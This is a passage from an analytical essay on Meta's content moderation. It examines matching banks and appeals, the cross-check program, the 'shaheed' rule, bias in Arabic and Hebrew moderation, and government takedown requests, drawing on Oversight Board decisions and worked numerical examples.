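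### Connecting appeals to the bank

Meta also had a system to detect when users repeatedly won appeals over a banked image. Around the time of the removal, it alerted an engineering team, but a month later nobody had reviewed the entry. The image therefore stayed in the bank, and each successful appeal restored only one post. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for reviewing the entry.

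The Board recommended that Meta review a bank entry when it draws many appeals and a high share of them succeed. It also wanted a time limit for removing a harmless image from the bank after that trigger, and it asked Meta to publish the error rate for each policy's banks. If ten successful appeals had been enough to suspend the entry, the other 200 or so users might never have needed to appeal.

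In its reply, published in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon Depicting*, Meta partly accepts the trigger and the time limit. It expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses action on a group of matching posts after a few successful appeals, provided that the success rate is high enough. Harmless images would then move to an "ignore" bank, so the software would leave future copies alone. Because different teams run different banks, Meta planned to introduce these changes gradually and let each bank keep its own deadlines. For some established banks, staff were already pulling out heavily appealed content within 48 hours for possible review.

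Meta refused to publish error rates for the banks. It argued that matching is one part of a larger system, in which a later step may correct an earlier error, and that separate figures could confuse people. The first point is reasonable in general, but in Colombia the later steps reversed 210 removals and left the error in the bank. An error rate for that bank would have measured this problem.

Progress was slow. In March 2024 the Oversight Board's *H2 2023 Transparency Report* (2024) said only that Meta had been refining how it reassessed banked content after successful appeals. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a status table updated on August 7, 2026, lists the appeals trigger as complete in partial form and the error rates as closed without action. The table still shows the time limit as in progress, but it may be out of date, because Meta's report on the second half of 2025 had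 already marked the limit complete.

That report describes a new procedure. When the system detects a high volume of matches for a banked file, it pauses enforcement so that someone can review the entry. If nobody finishes the review within the target time, the pause becomes permanent. Removals therefore stop if an alert is ignored, whereas in 2022 they continued.

This should help with an image that thousands of people share in a week, even if none of them appeals. It may not help with a cartoon that a few people post each day, because the procedure responds to the number of matches. Platforms still need the appeals signal for images like that, and the signal depends on who decides the appeals. Software rejected the appeal over the Al-Shifa video by relying on the original score. If a platform handled appeals against a bank the same way, none would succeed and the platform would get no signal.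 Human reviewers may also defer to the bank's guidance if they see it beside the post.

The pause could also affect the removal of harmful content, because a terrorist attack video that thousands of accounts upload at once would produce a similar sudden rise in matches. Meta's public summary mentions no exception for such videos. The full document may contain one, but Meta gave it to the Board in confidence, so outsiders cannot check. The Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* explains that, when grading Meta, the Board separates changes demonstrated by published information from changes that Meta only reports.

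### A classifier's mistake in Brazil

The Board had dealt with another automated removal in one of its first cases, decided in January 2021. An Instagram user in Brazil had posted a pink image for "Pink October", a breast cancer awareness campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of them with visible nipples. A nudity classifier removed the post without human involvement. Meta's rules allowed nipples for medical and educational purposes, and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image, but the software did not take them into account.

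In Colombia, software copied a mistake that people had made, while in Brazil the software made the mistake itself. No single entry was at fault in Brazil, so Meta had to improve how Instagram recognized context, including text inside pictures, which it did in July 2021. According to the Oversight Board, over 30 days in early 2023 the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 more posts that software would previously have removed. That is about 83 posts a day, less than half of one person's work at 200 reviews a day. The figure does not include how many of those posts the reviewers left up, though a person who reads the heading on such a picture can see at once what it is for.

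The Board also asked Meta to clarify in Instagram's guidelines that users may show nipples to raise awareness of breast cancer. The Oversight Board's tracker lists this change as demonstrated by published information. Outsiders can confirm it by reading the revised guideline, but they cannot check changes to Meta's banks because only Meta can see inside them.

### When removing every copy is the aim

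The case for matching banks is strongest for child sexual abuse images. No caption or political purpose makes them acceptable, so software can check the file alone without missing relevant context. In the last three months of 2025, Meta's platforms sent more than 2 million reports about shared or re-shared photos and videos of this abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organization that collects such reports. Having a person review each copy again would delay its removal and expose more reviewers to the abuse. Care is still needed when adding an image to the bank, because a false match could lead to a report accusing an innocent person of a serious crime.

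Much the same reasoning applies to sexual images shared without the subject's consent, since consent does not depend on who posts the picture. In 2024 the Board considered two fake nude images, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian public figure. Meta had added the American image to its bank after media reports, but did not add the Indian one until the Board asked. Without a bank entry, a victim may have to find and report every copy herself.

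The defense applies less fully to known terrorist videos, because Meta lets users condemn, neutrally discuss and report on dangerous organizations. Automatic deletion suits a propaganda film as a group released it, since few people need to post the whole film to make a point about it. But a news report may include a clip from the same film, and a fingerprint of the footage cannot show that a journalist is criticizing it.

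Extremist symbols are harder still because the same design may have innocent uses. Meta's *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) describes three Instagram posts that the company referred to the Board. One combined the words "Slavic Army" with a kolovrat, a type of swastika that neo-Nazis use but some pagans also use with no apparent extremist intent. Another showed drawings of an Odal rune, an old letter that Nazis adopted, wrapped around a sword. The Board agreed with Meta that the kolovrat post should come down and the rune drawings should stay up.

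Meta's banks for dangerous organizations include symbols that neo-Nazis use but that pagans and historians also post. Taking the Colombian cartoon out of the bank ended the error, but taking out one of these symbols would leave some neo-Nazi posts up, while keeping it in removes some posts by pagans and historians. For these images, it makes more sense for a match to send the post to a human reviewer than to delete it.

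The Board asked Meta to detect when a symbol was causing large numbers of wrongful removals. Meta replied that its existing alerts covered the symbols in its banks, and by the end of 2025 it was still considering whether to do more. Nobody outside the company can tell how large the problem is. According to the Oversight Board's *More Transparency Needed Over Banned Symbols Linked to Hate Groups*, Meta does not collect sufficiently detailed data on how it enforces these rules.

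The defense mostly does not cover political cartoons, slogans and protest photographs, because their meaning often depends on who posts them and why. Platforms can still protect them with banks. Once reviewers have found a cartoon harmless, adding it to an "ignore" bank can keep every copy online, even those that a classifier or a hurried reviewer might otherwise remove.

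## Cross-check: who was given human review at Meta

Meta's software deleted the Colombian cartoon without human review. But when Meta found that a post from one of several hundred thousand favored accounts had broken a rule, it left the post up until other people had reviewed it. Meta calls this system cross-check and has run it in some form since 2013, according to its *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*.

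The Wall Street Journal exposed cross-check in September 2021, using internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. It reported that the system exempted Meta's most influential users from normal moderation and that some staff thought this "not publicly defensible". Some users had 24 hours to edit or delete a violating post before facing any penalty. The Oversight Board had learned of the system only months earlier, when it asked Meta whether Donald Trump's accounts had received special treatment. After the Journal's reports, the Board complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming, and Meta asked it for advice. The Board responded in December 2022 with its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*. Meta fully answered 58 of the Board's 74 questions.

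### Lists and the ranker

The older part of cross-check relies on lists of users and other entities, such as pages. The lists had about 660,000 entries in October 2021. Until September 2020, most Meta employees could add to them.

When software or a reviewer decided that a listed account had broken a rule, the post went to a regional team that knew the local market. If that team agreed, the post went to the Early Response Team, the first people with authority to remove it. They could pass a difficult case to policy, legal and communications staff, and then to senior leadership. A post could go through five reviews, counting the original decision. As soon as any reviewer found no violation, the process ended and the post stayed up.

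This stopping rule strongly favors the person who posted. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that each reviewer misjudges 15 percent of posts, and that the regional team and the Early Response Team err independently. A harmless post then comes down only if both are wrong, about 2 percent of the time, while a violating post stays up if either is wrong, about 28 percent of the time. In practice, their errors were less independent, because the Early Response Team often didn't know the language and relied on the regional team's translations and notes.

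The Early Response Team could also leave up a violating post because it was newsworthy, or because it broke the letter of a policy but not its purpose. Ordinary reviewers couldn't do either. Through cross-check, about 0.01 percent of the posts that Meta had marked for enforcement reached people with these powers. The Oversight Board therefore called it misleading for Meta to say that the same policies applied to everyone. Meta replies that cross-check reviewers apply the same Community Standards as everyone else. The written standards are the same, but listed users were far more likely to benefit from the exceptions.

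Meta added a second route in 2021 and opened it to all users in early 2022. Software called the cross-check ranker scores every post marked for enforcement. The score depends on how sensitive the topic and the account are, how severe the penalty would be, how likely the decision is to be wrong and how many people will probably see the post. Posts with high scores join a queue for human review, but reviewers had to handle posts from the listed accounts first.

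| | Listed account | Ordinary account, post chosen by the ranker | Ordinary account, post not chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra human review | Guaranteed | Only if reviewers have time | None before enforcement |
| While the post waits | Fully visible | Fully visible | No wait |
| If nobody gets to it | Stays up | Meta enforces the original decision after two to four days | Meta enforces at once |
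| Reviewed posts found harmless | 30% to 90%, depending on the period | 70% to 80% | No comparable figure |

A shortage of reviewers thus helped listed users, whose posts stayed up longer, and hurt ordinary users, whose posts came down without the review that the ranker had recommended. The Board thought it highly likely that many of the posts not reviewed in time were harmless. If 70 percent were harmless, Meta wrongly removed or restricted 700 of every 1,000. The actual share may be lower, because reviewers presumably reached the most doubtful posts first.

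The cross-check ranker gives the most weight to the sensitivity of the topic and the account. The Colombian cartoon would probably have scored low on every factor except the chance of a mistake.

A separate practice, which Meta calls "technical corrections", blocked enforcement of a particular rule against a particular account, with no review. It applied about a thousand times a day, mostly to rules on spam and impersonation. Meta admitted that different teams had sometimes granted the same account several exemptions, which together shielded it from a wide range of penalties.

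### What review prevented and what waiting cost

When the Board was gathering evidence, Meta was making about 100 million attempts to enforce its rules every day. Even if 99 percent had been correct, it would have made a million mistakes daily. The overturn rates in the table are good evidence that review caught some of them. Reviewers found that most of the posts the ranker chose broke no rule. The ranker selects likely mistakes, so this doesn't mean that most of Meta's removals are wrong.

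The range for listed accounts is harder to interpret. Cross-check was mainly preventing wrongful removals in periods when reviewers cleared 90 percent of the posts, but mainly keeping violations online for longer when they cleared 30 percent. The stopping rule also raises the rate, because one lenient reviewer is enough to clear a post. Meta could have checked a sample of the final decisions to see how many were right, but it gave the Oversight Board no sign that it measured whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

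Meta's target for the regional team's review was 12 to 120 hours, depending on the severity of the suspected violation. But a final decision on a listed account's post took more than five days on average. It took about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria, and one decision took 222 days. Users could like and share these posts until the decision. Meta told the Board that posts get most of their views soon after they go up, so a removal after 12 days prevents little of the harm.

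The Board's main example was a video on the Brazilian soccer player Neymar's accounts that included intimate images of another person without that person's consent. According to the Guardian, the video stayed online for more than a day and, by the count in an internal review, received 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog of reviews. The normal penalty was to disable the account, but Meta only removed the content. It later announced a deal for Neymar to stream games exclusively on Facebook.

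The video was not a borderline case. The argument for deferral is that people should review the posts the software is likely to get wrong. A list instead sends reviewers every flagged post from certain speakers, including obvious violations, which gather views while taking up reviewers' time.

Delay can cancel the benefit of review even for a post that is truly uncertain. In the earlier worked example, which assumed instant review, reviewing a post with a 67 percent chance of breaking the rule had an expected cost of 0.6, against 1.33 for the best automatic decision. If the post instead stays visible while it waits and gets 80 percent of its views before the decision, most of the harm from a violation happens before a reviewer can remove it. The expected cost of review then rises to about 1.51, and the platform would do better to let the software decide. With these numbers, review stops being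 worthwhile for any post once about 65 percent of the views come before the decision.

Hiding every post during review would also cause harm, because harmless posts would lose their audience. Restoring a protest announcement after the protest, for example, does little for the organizers. The default should depend on which error does more damage, so it makes sense to hide a suspected intimate image and leave up a suspected insult. Meta used one default for nearly everything. It told the Board that it generally put preventing wrongful removals ahead of limiting views of violating posts, "due to the perception of censorship".

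### Who got on the lists

Meta defended cross-check by pointing to journalists in conflict zones and people who repost abuse to condemn it, but its criteria were clearer for other groups. A dedicated team made sure that eligible government officials and organizations were on the lists. Businesses, media organizations and creators could qualify through their spending or the revenue they generated. For journalists and human rights defenders, Meta had no comprehensive system and relied on scattered decisions by its own staff. Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to deal with the complaint if it made a mistake.

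Users in a high-revenue market got a disproportionate share of list review. The United States and Canada had 9 percent of Facebook's monthly users but supplied 42 percent of the content that went through list review. Average revenue per person there was about 12 times that in the Asia-Pacific region. Some of the gap may reflect how often famous Americans post, but Americans and Canadians also made up 20 percent of the list entries, more than twice their share of users.

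The Board could not tell how many of the listed accounts belonged to ministers and how many to their critics. Meta refused to hand over the lists, citing privacy law, and after almost five months supplied only limited data, such as the type of account, its country and whether Meta considered it "civic". That category included state bodies, elected officials, candidates and influencers.

Verfassungsblog's *Articulating Legitimacy through Policy Recommendations* (2022) accused the Board of criticizing design choices that its own structure repeats. The Board is indeed highly selective. In the second quarter of 2023, users submitted nearly 100,000 cases and it published six decisions. But unlike cross-check in 2021, the Board publishes its reasons, and its decisions are meant to change the rules for everyone else.

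### What Meta changed

The Board made 32 recommendations. It wanted Meta to separate accounts that matter for human rights or public debate from those that matter to its business, so that a reporter in Syria would not compete with an advertiser for the same reviewers. The Board also said Meta should publish the criteria for each list, let people apply, publicly mark the accounts of politicians and business partners, and remove repeat offenders from the lists. It recommended that Meta hide or remove suspected severe violations while people review them, and guarantee some reviewer time for posts that the ranker selects.

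Meta accepted 11 recommendations in full and 15 in part, said it would study one and rejected five. It agreed to separate the lists where possible but said the line between business and human rights was often unclear. It would describe the categories publicly but keep the detailed criteria secret, because publishing them would help people game the system. It declined to take applications for similar reasons. Meta also refused to mark accounts, which it said would attract attackers. The Board had already considered that risk and thought extra account security could manage it. Users can now ask Meta to take them off a list, but Meta will not tell them whether they were ever on one.

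The Board had described flagged posts as staying up until the reviews were over, whatever the risk. Meta said it was already removing some extremely serious posts while they awaited review and would continue to do so. It declined to publish how many views violating posts gained during the wait, a figure that would show how well the practice works.

The Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* says that Meta had cleared the backlog for listed accounts and cut the time to resolve 90 percent of cases by 96 percent between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023. That cut would shorten a five-day wait to about five hours. The figure excludes the other 10 percent of cases, which may well include the slowest. Meta had also shortened its list of technical corrections by 55 percent.

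In March 2025, the teams running cross-check asked the Board how to cover more users, according to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. Meta then put more money into a system called Dynamic Multi Review, which sends a case to additional reviewers until a majority agrees. The number of reviewers depends on factors like how widely a post is spreading and how much harm it could do, so an ordinary user can benefit without being on a cross-check list. Specialists still review the most sensitive posts about activism and journalism.

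### Political speech or people in office

There are good reasons to give politicians and journalists extra review. Their posts are unusually likely to mention violence, armed groups and slurs in ways that software misclassifies. Opponents can organize mass reporting against them. Voters also have an interest in seeing what their leaders say, even when it is offensive. The Oversight Board accepted much of this reasoning and said that officials, candidates, journalists and human rights defenders should qualify.

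Cross-check most reliably protected people who already held power. Suppose a minister posts a slur against a minority, an activist with 300 followers quotes it to condemn it, and software flags both posts. Under the system the Board examined, the minister's post would stay up for days while several people considered whether it was newsworthy. The activist's post would come down immediately unless the ranker selected it for review. If it was selected but nobody had time to review it, it would come down after two to four days. Leaving the minister's post up could also harm the minority it targeted.

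Meta has a parity rule for civic accounts. If it lists one cabinet ministry, for example, it lists every ministry in that country's government. This prevents favoritism between departments but doesn't extend to opposition movements. Meta also says that it lists political dissidents and human rights defenders whom states may target. Some of them have surely benefited, but nobody outside the company knows how many.

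On this evidence, cross-check protected political speech, but it protected officeholders more dependably than their critics. Meta has not published the counts that would show whether it also caused more wrongful removals on one side of politics. The system is designed to apply the rules unevenly. A platform could defend that for speech that is both important and easy to misjudge, but not because the speaker buys advertisements or has access to executives. Extra review may be a local reporter's only chance to have a mistake caught, whereas a president whose post is removed will usually get someone's attention anyway.

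The same problem returned in October 2026, when Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, the American protest coalition, during a national day of action. According to the No Kings Coalition (2026), the account was invisible for about an hour and a half and its administrators were locked out for more than four hours. The Oversight Board (2026) said it was unclear why Meta had not included the coalition in cross-check, which also covers account removals and would have required a person to review the suspension first. Brazilian campaigns were promised review within two hours that year, but a promise to campaigns doesn't help a movement that has no candidate.

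Holding office did not guarantee protection either. Meta's fraud enforcement wrongly hit President Lula's advertising accounts, and the Board said the decision should have gone to expert reviewers. Meta could easily wait an hour before suspending an established political account, since the organizers are known and a reviewer can check the account's record. It could skip the delay for accounts it suspects have been hacked, where waiting an hour might do real damage.

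## The word "shaheed" and the moderation of Arabic posts

Meta's cross-check program protected some people's posts more than others', but on paper its rule on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", applied to everyone. Until 2024, Meta removed any post it found that used the word for someone on its list of dangerous people, whether the writer was an official, a reporter or a grieving relative. Meta accepted that it was probably removing a lot of speech that praised nobody, particularly by Arabic speakers.

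### How the rule worked

The rule belonged to Meta's policy on dangerous organizations and individuals, the same policy under which software deleted the Colombian cartoon. Meta keeps a list of terrorist groups, hate groups and criminal gangs, along with individual members and the perpetrators of attacks. It doesn't publish the list, which includes at least every foreign terrorist organization, global terrorist and drug kingpin designated by the American government. Until December 2023 the policy prohibited "praise" of anyone in the list's top tier, though users could report on these people, discuss them neutrally or condemn them.

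Meta reasoned that "martyr" implies a death in a good cause, so anyone who called a listed person "shaheed" was praising him. It also refused to apply the usual exceptions, so a newspaper could report that a militant leader had died, but Meta would remove the report if it called him "shaheed". Each removal brought a severe strike, which leads to suspension faster than an ordinary one. Users had little chance of knowing this, because the public rules contained only an example about calling a convicted terrorist a martyr. In December 2023 Meta replaced the ban on praise with bans on "glorification" and "unclear references". It deleted the example but continued to remove posts for using the word.

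The word "shaheed" has many uses, as the Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* explains. It can refer to bearing witness, and it is a first name and in some regions a surname. Arabic speakers use it for soldiers, for people who die performing a religious duty, and for victims of accidents, disasters and massacres. New Zealand's government used the plural, "shuhada", for the people murdered in the Christchurch shooting. Many other languages have borrowed the word. Some people also use it to glorify killers, and terrorist organizations do so deliberately.

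The Board gave examples of posts that the rule caught. In one, a resident complains about the state of a local road named after a listed man, with "shaheed" in its name. In another, a human rights defender condemns a government for executing a listed man without trial.

A ban like this is easy to apply consistently because a reviewer or a program has to find the word and the name but doesn't have to work out what the writer meant. Even when applied consistently, it removed the complaint about the road. It also encouraged the mistaken removal of posts that didn't break the rule. For example, a woman might call her brother, who died in a terrorist attack, a shaheed and condemn the attackers by name. She wouldn't have called any listed person a shaheed, but her post would contain both the word and a listed name. The Board thought that Meta's approach invited such mistakes.

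Meta's measure of precision would count the removal of the woman's post as a mistake but not the removal of the road complaint, because the complaint did break the rule. Sending the complaint to a fluent Arabic speaker would not have saved it, since reviewers had to follow the same rule. Deferral to a human reviewer can correct software that misreads a post, but the complaint was removed because Meta had decided in advance that the context didn't matter.

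Meta told the Board that "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. It did not publish the number of removals or say publicly how many of the removed posts were harmless. Its staff had started to reconsider the rule in 2020. They found that the word's meaning depended on context, but could not agree on a replacement rule that would work for so many posts.

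### The Board's narrower rule

In February 2023 Meta presented the Board with three choices. It could keep the ban, or it could allow the word only when a reviewer had established a permitted purpose, such as news reporting, and the post contained no signal of violence. The third choice was to allow the word unless the post contained such a signal or broke another rule. Meta warned that checking every use for a permitted purpose would require much more human review and lead to many more errors.

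The Board asked Meta 41 written questions, held roundtables and received 101 public comments, 72 from the United States and Canada and only 15 from the Middle East and North Africa. It was finishing its opinion when Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, and delayed publication to check whether the war had changed how people used the word. Researchers examined more than 12,000 public posts and found two that supported Hamas. Nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties without mentioning any listed group or person.

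Outside researchers can see only the posts that Meta has left up, so this sample would miss posts that praised Hamas and were quickly removed. The Board therefore asked Meta, which can also see removed posts, and Meta reported no change in how people used or understood the word. This is decent evidence that the war hadn't changed the word's meaning, but it doesn't show what share of the removed posts glorified anyone.

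In March 2024 the Oversight Board recommended that Meta end its ban on calling listed people "shaheed". Meta would still remove such a post if it broke another rule, showed a weapon, stated an intention to use or carry one (or urged others to), or referred to an event that Meta had designated, such as a terrorist attack. Even then, the exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation would apply. Meta had suggested six signals for removal. The Board rejected two of them, references to military language and to the destruction of property, as too broad. It dropped a third, calls for violence, because a separate rule already prohibits them.

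| Post calling a listed man "shaheed" | Old rule | Board's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint about a road named after him | Removed | Stays up |
| Official press release confirming his death | Removed | Stays up |
| The same press release with a photo of him holding a rifle | Removed | Stays up if the reviewer recognizes neutral reporting |
| Uncaptioned photo of a protest with his name on placards | Removed | May still come down as an "unclear reference" |
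| Celebration of an attack he carried out | Removed | Removed |

A press release that shows a rifle can still be a borderline case. The Oversight Board noted that news outlets commonly illustrate a militant's death with a picture of him armed, so reviewers need training to recognize reporting. Meta replied that, at its scale, it may be hard to tell whether such a post is neutral.

A minority of the Board preferred to keep the ban or to require a permitted purpose before allowing the word. Some of them argued that the word can help terrorist groups radicalize and recruit people, and that this danger justified the restriction on free expression. Others thought that, without good data on the harm or the wrongful removals, Meta should err on the side of safety. *Shaheed* (2024), by CyberWell, a group that monitors antisemitism online, warned that the looser rule would promote pro-terror content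 when Meta was already failing to enforce its rules against such content.

The majority replied that no research had shown that the word increased violence, although individual attackers had been drawn to martyrdom. I think the majority had the better argument, because the bans on glorification, support and incitement remained in place. The minority was right about the missing data, but only Meta could have supplied most of it.

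Meta then tested the new rule on a sample of real posts. In July 2024 it concluded that the Board's three signals caught the most potentially harmful content and accepted the rule in full, according to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024). Meta refused to publish how many people and groups are on its list, or how accurate its enforcement is in each language. The digital rights group SMEX criticized the response as vague about thresholds and how Meta would carry out the changes.

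The Board's data team later found that the number of daily posts containing the word and receiving more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5 percent across Facebook and Instagram, as reported in Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025). This suggests that the change let people say more, though a surge of news from the region could also explain the increase. The figure covers only widely viewed posts and doesn't show how many of the additional ones glorified violence.

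### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

The ban on "shaheed" was one of several reasons Arabic speakers lost harmless posts. In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into fighting in which Hamas fired rockets at Israel and Israel bombed Gaza. Users complained that Meta was removing Palestinian posts, and the Oversight Board asked for an independent review of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which published its findings in September 2022.

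BSR found more wrongful removals and penalties in Arabic than in Hebrew, even after adjusting for the number of speakers. Meta's software was also much more likely to flag Arabic posts than Hebrew posts as possible violations before anybody reported them. In Hebrew the bigger problem was missed violations. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. BSR also found that Meta had wrongly penalized Israeli accounts and left up incitement against Israelis.

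Meta had too few reviewers in Arabic or Hebrew when the number of cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days. It also had trouble matching Arabic posts to reviewers. Arabic dialects differ considerably, and Meta may not have sent Palestinian posts to people who understood Palestinian Arabic. The reviewers' decisions became training data, so the classifier probably learned their mistakes. Hebrew is more standardized and most of its speakers live in Israel, so a Hebrew reviewer was likely to understand both the language and the events.

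One error occurred when a contractor updated a blocklist with names from the US Treasury. The names included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and the contractor added the hashtag #AlAqsa. Instagram then hid search results for the hashtag, which people were using to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Other errors lasted longer because the strike for a wrongful removal stayed on the account if the user didn't appeal, and it could reduce how many people saw later posts.

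BSR found no evidence of intentional bias, where a company deliberately treats some people differently, but it found several instances of unintentional bias, where a neutral-looking policy affects some people more than others. American terrorism lists focus disproportionately on Muslim individuals and organizations, and Hamas governs Gaza, so Palestinians are more likely to break the rule on dangerous organizations when they discuss their own politics. The rule had no exception for praising a listed group's work in government, so someone in Gaza who praised a Hamas-run ministry for reopening a clinic could have broken it.

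BSR based its conclusion about intent on staff interviews and on documents and data that Meta supplied, sources that might not reveal a hidden motive. Its conclusion about effects is better supported, though Meta's data wasn't good enough for BSR to publish the figures. BSR also had no data on how often posts in each language actually broke the rules.

### One threshold, two languages

Suppose a platform uses the same classifier and threshold for two languages, and people write a million permitted posts in each. The classifier was trained mainly on Language A and misclassifies idioms in Language B, so it wrongly removes 1 percent of the permitted posts in A and 5 percent in B. Suppose also that more posts in Language B actually break the rules, perhaps because its speakers are living through a war.

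| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted posts | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Violations removed | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |

The platform applies its rule evenly, but speakers of Language B bear five times the burden. Precision is the same in both languages, so a company could truthfully report that its removals are equally accurate in each. To find the difference, it has to count how many of the permitted posts in each language it removed.

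If errors are independent, someone who writes 20 permitted posts has an 18 percent chance of having at least one wrongly removed in Language A, and a 64 percent chance in Language B. If strikes are severe, a few wrongful removals could lead to the loss of the user's account.

A team of 30 reviewers, each checking 400 posts a day, could review the 250,000 removals in Language B in about three weeks if they worked every day. If they got 15 percent wrong, wrongful removals would fall to 7,500, but 30,000 real violations would be restored. If they didn't know the dialect and got 40 percent wrong, those figures would be 20,000 and 80,000. Human review can therefore equalize the burden, but it is far less useful when the platform sends posts to reviewers who don't know the dialect.

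### Lower thresholds in October 2023

After the attacks of October 7, abusive comments rose sharply on Instagram, and Meta stopped using a single threshold for suppressing them. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner et al., 2023), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that Meta adjusted its filters and then tightened them again only for the Palestinian territories. According to the Journal's figures, cited in Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, the threshold fell from 80 percent to 40 percent across the region, and then to 25 percent for Palestinians. Muslim employees objected on an internal forum, and one wrote that Meta's words and actions seemed "completely opposed".

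Meta explained that more of the comments from the Palestinian territories broke its rules, so it needed a lower threshold there to get the same results as elsewhere. On this account, Meta was trying to equalize the amount of abuse that remained. That protects people who read the comments, but it also suppresses more harmless comments from the Palestinian territories. If the scores were accurate, a comment scored 0.3 had a 70 percent chance of being harmless wherever it came from, but Meta would have suppressed it in the Palestinian territories and left it up in Israel.

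The lower threshold would be easier to defend if the classifier scored abuse in Palestinian Arabic too low, so that a score of 0.25 there was equivalent to 0.4 elsewhere. BSR had already found that Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for this dialect. But the classifiers could also have scored harmless comments too high, in which case lowering the threshold made things worse. Meta could have checked by having people who know the dialect label a sample of comments from each territory.

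The wider changes to thresholds also affected posts sympathetic to Israel. Besides the Al-Shifa video, Meta's software removed a video that appeared to show Hamas kidnapping a woman on October 7. The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes* attributes both removals to the lower thresholds. Meta limited the damage to accounts by withholding the usual strikes for videos that matched its banks. It later said it had lifted most of its temporary measures, but campaigners replied in 7amleh's *Civil society statement in response to Meta’s letter* that there was no clear evidence of this.

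### What Human Rights Watch counted

In October 2023 Human Rights Watch asked social media users for evidence of censorship of any viewpoint about Israel and Palestine. By November 28 it had received 1,285 reports. Its researchers looked at screenshots, notices from Meta and the surrounding discussion, and excluded cases with too little evidence or with speech that might incite violence or hatred. Its report on the remaining 1,050 cases from more than 60 countries, *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023), found that Meta had restricted peaceful support for Palestine in 1,049 of them. In the other, Meta had removed a post that opposed a ceasefire until Hamas released all its hostages.

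Many of the individual errors are hard to defend. Meta used its nudity rule to remove a picture of a dead father holding his dead daughter, both fully clothed. It removed comments such as "Ceasefire Now" as spam, the reason it gave most often in these cases. It also removed reposts of news reports because they mentioned Hamas. More than 300 users gave evidence that they could not appeal, often because the appeal button didn't work. In a similar case from that month, Meta removed a post linking to a Washington Post article on the history of the conflict, then restored it after the Oversight Board asked about it.

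Some of the removed comments are more contested. Human Rights Watch considered "From the river to the sea, Palestine will be free" peaceful on its face, but police in Vienna had banned a protest over the slogan that October. A platform might reasonably send a comment containing it to a reviewer. If the platform removes the comment as spam, it doesn't address what the slogan means or give the user a useful explanation to challenge on appeal.

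The ratio of 1,049 to 1 doesn't measure how Meta treated the two sides, because people chose whether to report. Human Rights Watch has accused Israel of apartheid, so Israel's supporters had less reason to contact it. The organization posted its appeal for reports in English and Arabic on Instagram, X and TikTok, but in Hebrew only on X. It warned that the cases don't necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship, and said it had not attempted a global comparison.

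Only 27 of the cases in the Human Rights Watch audit were in languages other than English: Arabic, Danish, Dutch, French, German and Swedish. Poor understanding of Palestinian dialect therefore can't explain most of what the audit found. The spam filter, the rule on Hamas and the lower thresholds are likelier causes, since they could affect English speakers in London as much as Arabic speakers in Ramallah.

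Meta acknowledged errors but told the Guardian that "the implication that we deliberately and systemically suppress a particular voice is false." In the same statement, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly censors pro-Palestine voices on a global scale, HRW’s report claims*, Meta adds that 1,000 examples out of an enormous number of posts don't prove systemic censorship. Meta is right that the sample can't establish a rate, but it holds the data on wrongful removals that could show whether its moderation had the effect of suppressing a viewpoint. In its letter to Human Rights Watch, Meta also admitted that its temporary measures could inadvertently limit "harmless or even helpful content".

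### Requests from governments

Some removals begin with a government request. Israel's Cyber Unit, part of the State Attorney's Office, asks platforms to take down posts that it believes break the platforms' own rules. These requests need no court order. In 2021 the unit sent 5,990 requests, about 90 percent of them concerning Facebook and Instagram, and platforms complied with 82 percent. Meta's public figures for that year show only 291 items restricted in Israel under local law, because they leave out removals under Meta's own rules.

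According to press reports that Human Rights Watch cites, the unit sent another 9,500 requests in the five weeks after October 7, 2023. Nearly 60 percent went to Meta, and platforms complied with 94 percent of all the requests. The high compliance rate might mean that the unit reported real violations, or that reviewers deferred to a government. Either way, the unit had a direct route to Meta that few Palestinian users had. Even if every removal followed the rules, comparable posts by the other side would be more likely to stay up if nobody with similar access reported them.

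The requests have continued. Using company records, Biddle (2026) reported in *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* that Israel had urged Facebook and Instagram to take down posts supportive of Iran. In 2022, Meta agreed to BSR's recommendation that it publish the number of such requests, but in December 2025 it was still building the systems to count them.

### Complaints that antisemitic posts stay up

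Jewish organizations have complained mainly about missed violations. Groups that monitor antisemitism told BSR that Meta had failed to detect clearly antisemitic posts in May 2021. BSR couldn't verify their data, but it found that moderators lacked the cultural knowledge to recognize some antisemitism, and that Meta lacked staff who knew some of the smaller European languages in which it appeared. Meta counted hate speech as a whole without recording its targets, so it couldn't tell whether antisemitism had increased during the crisis.

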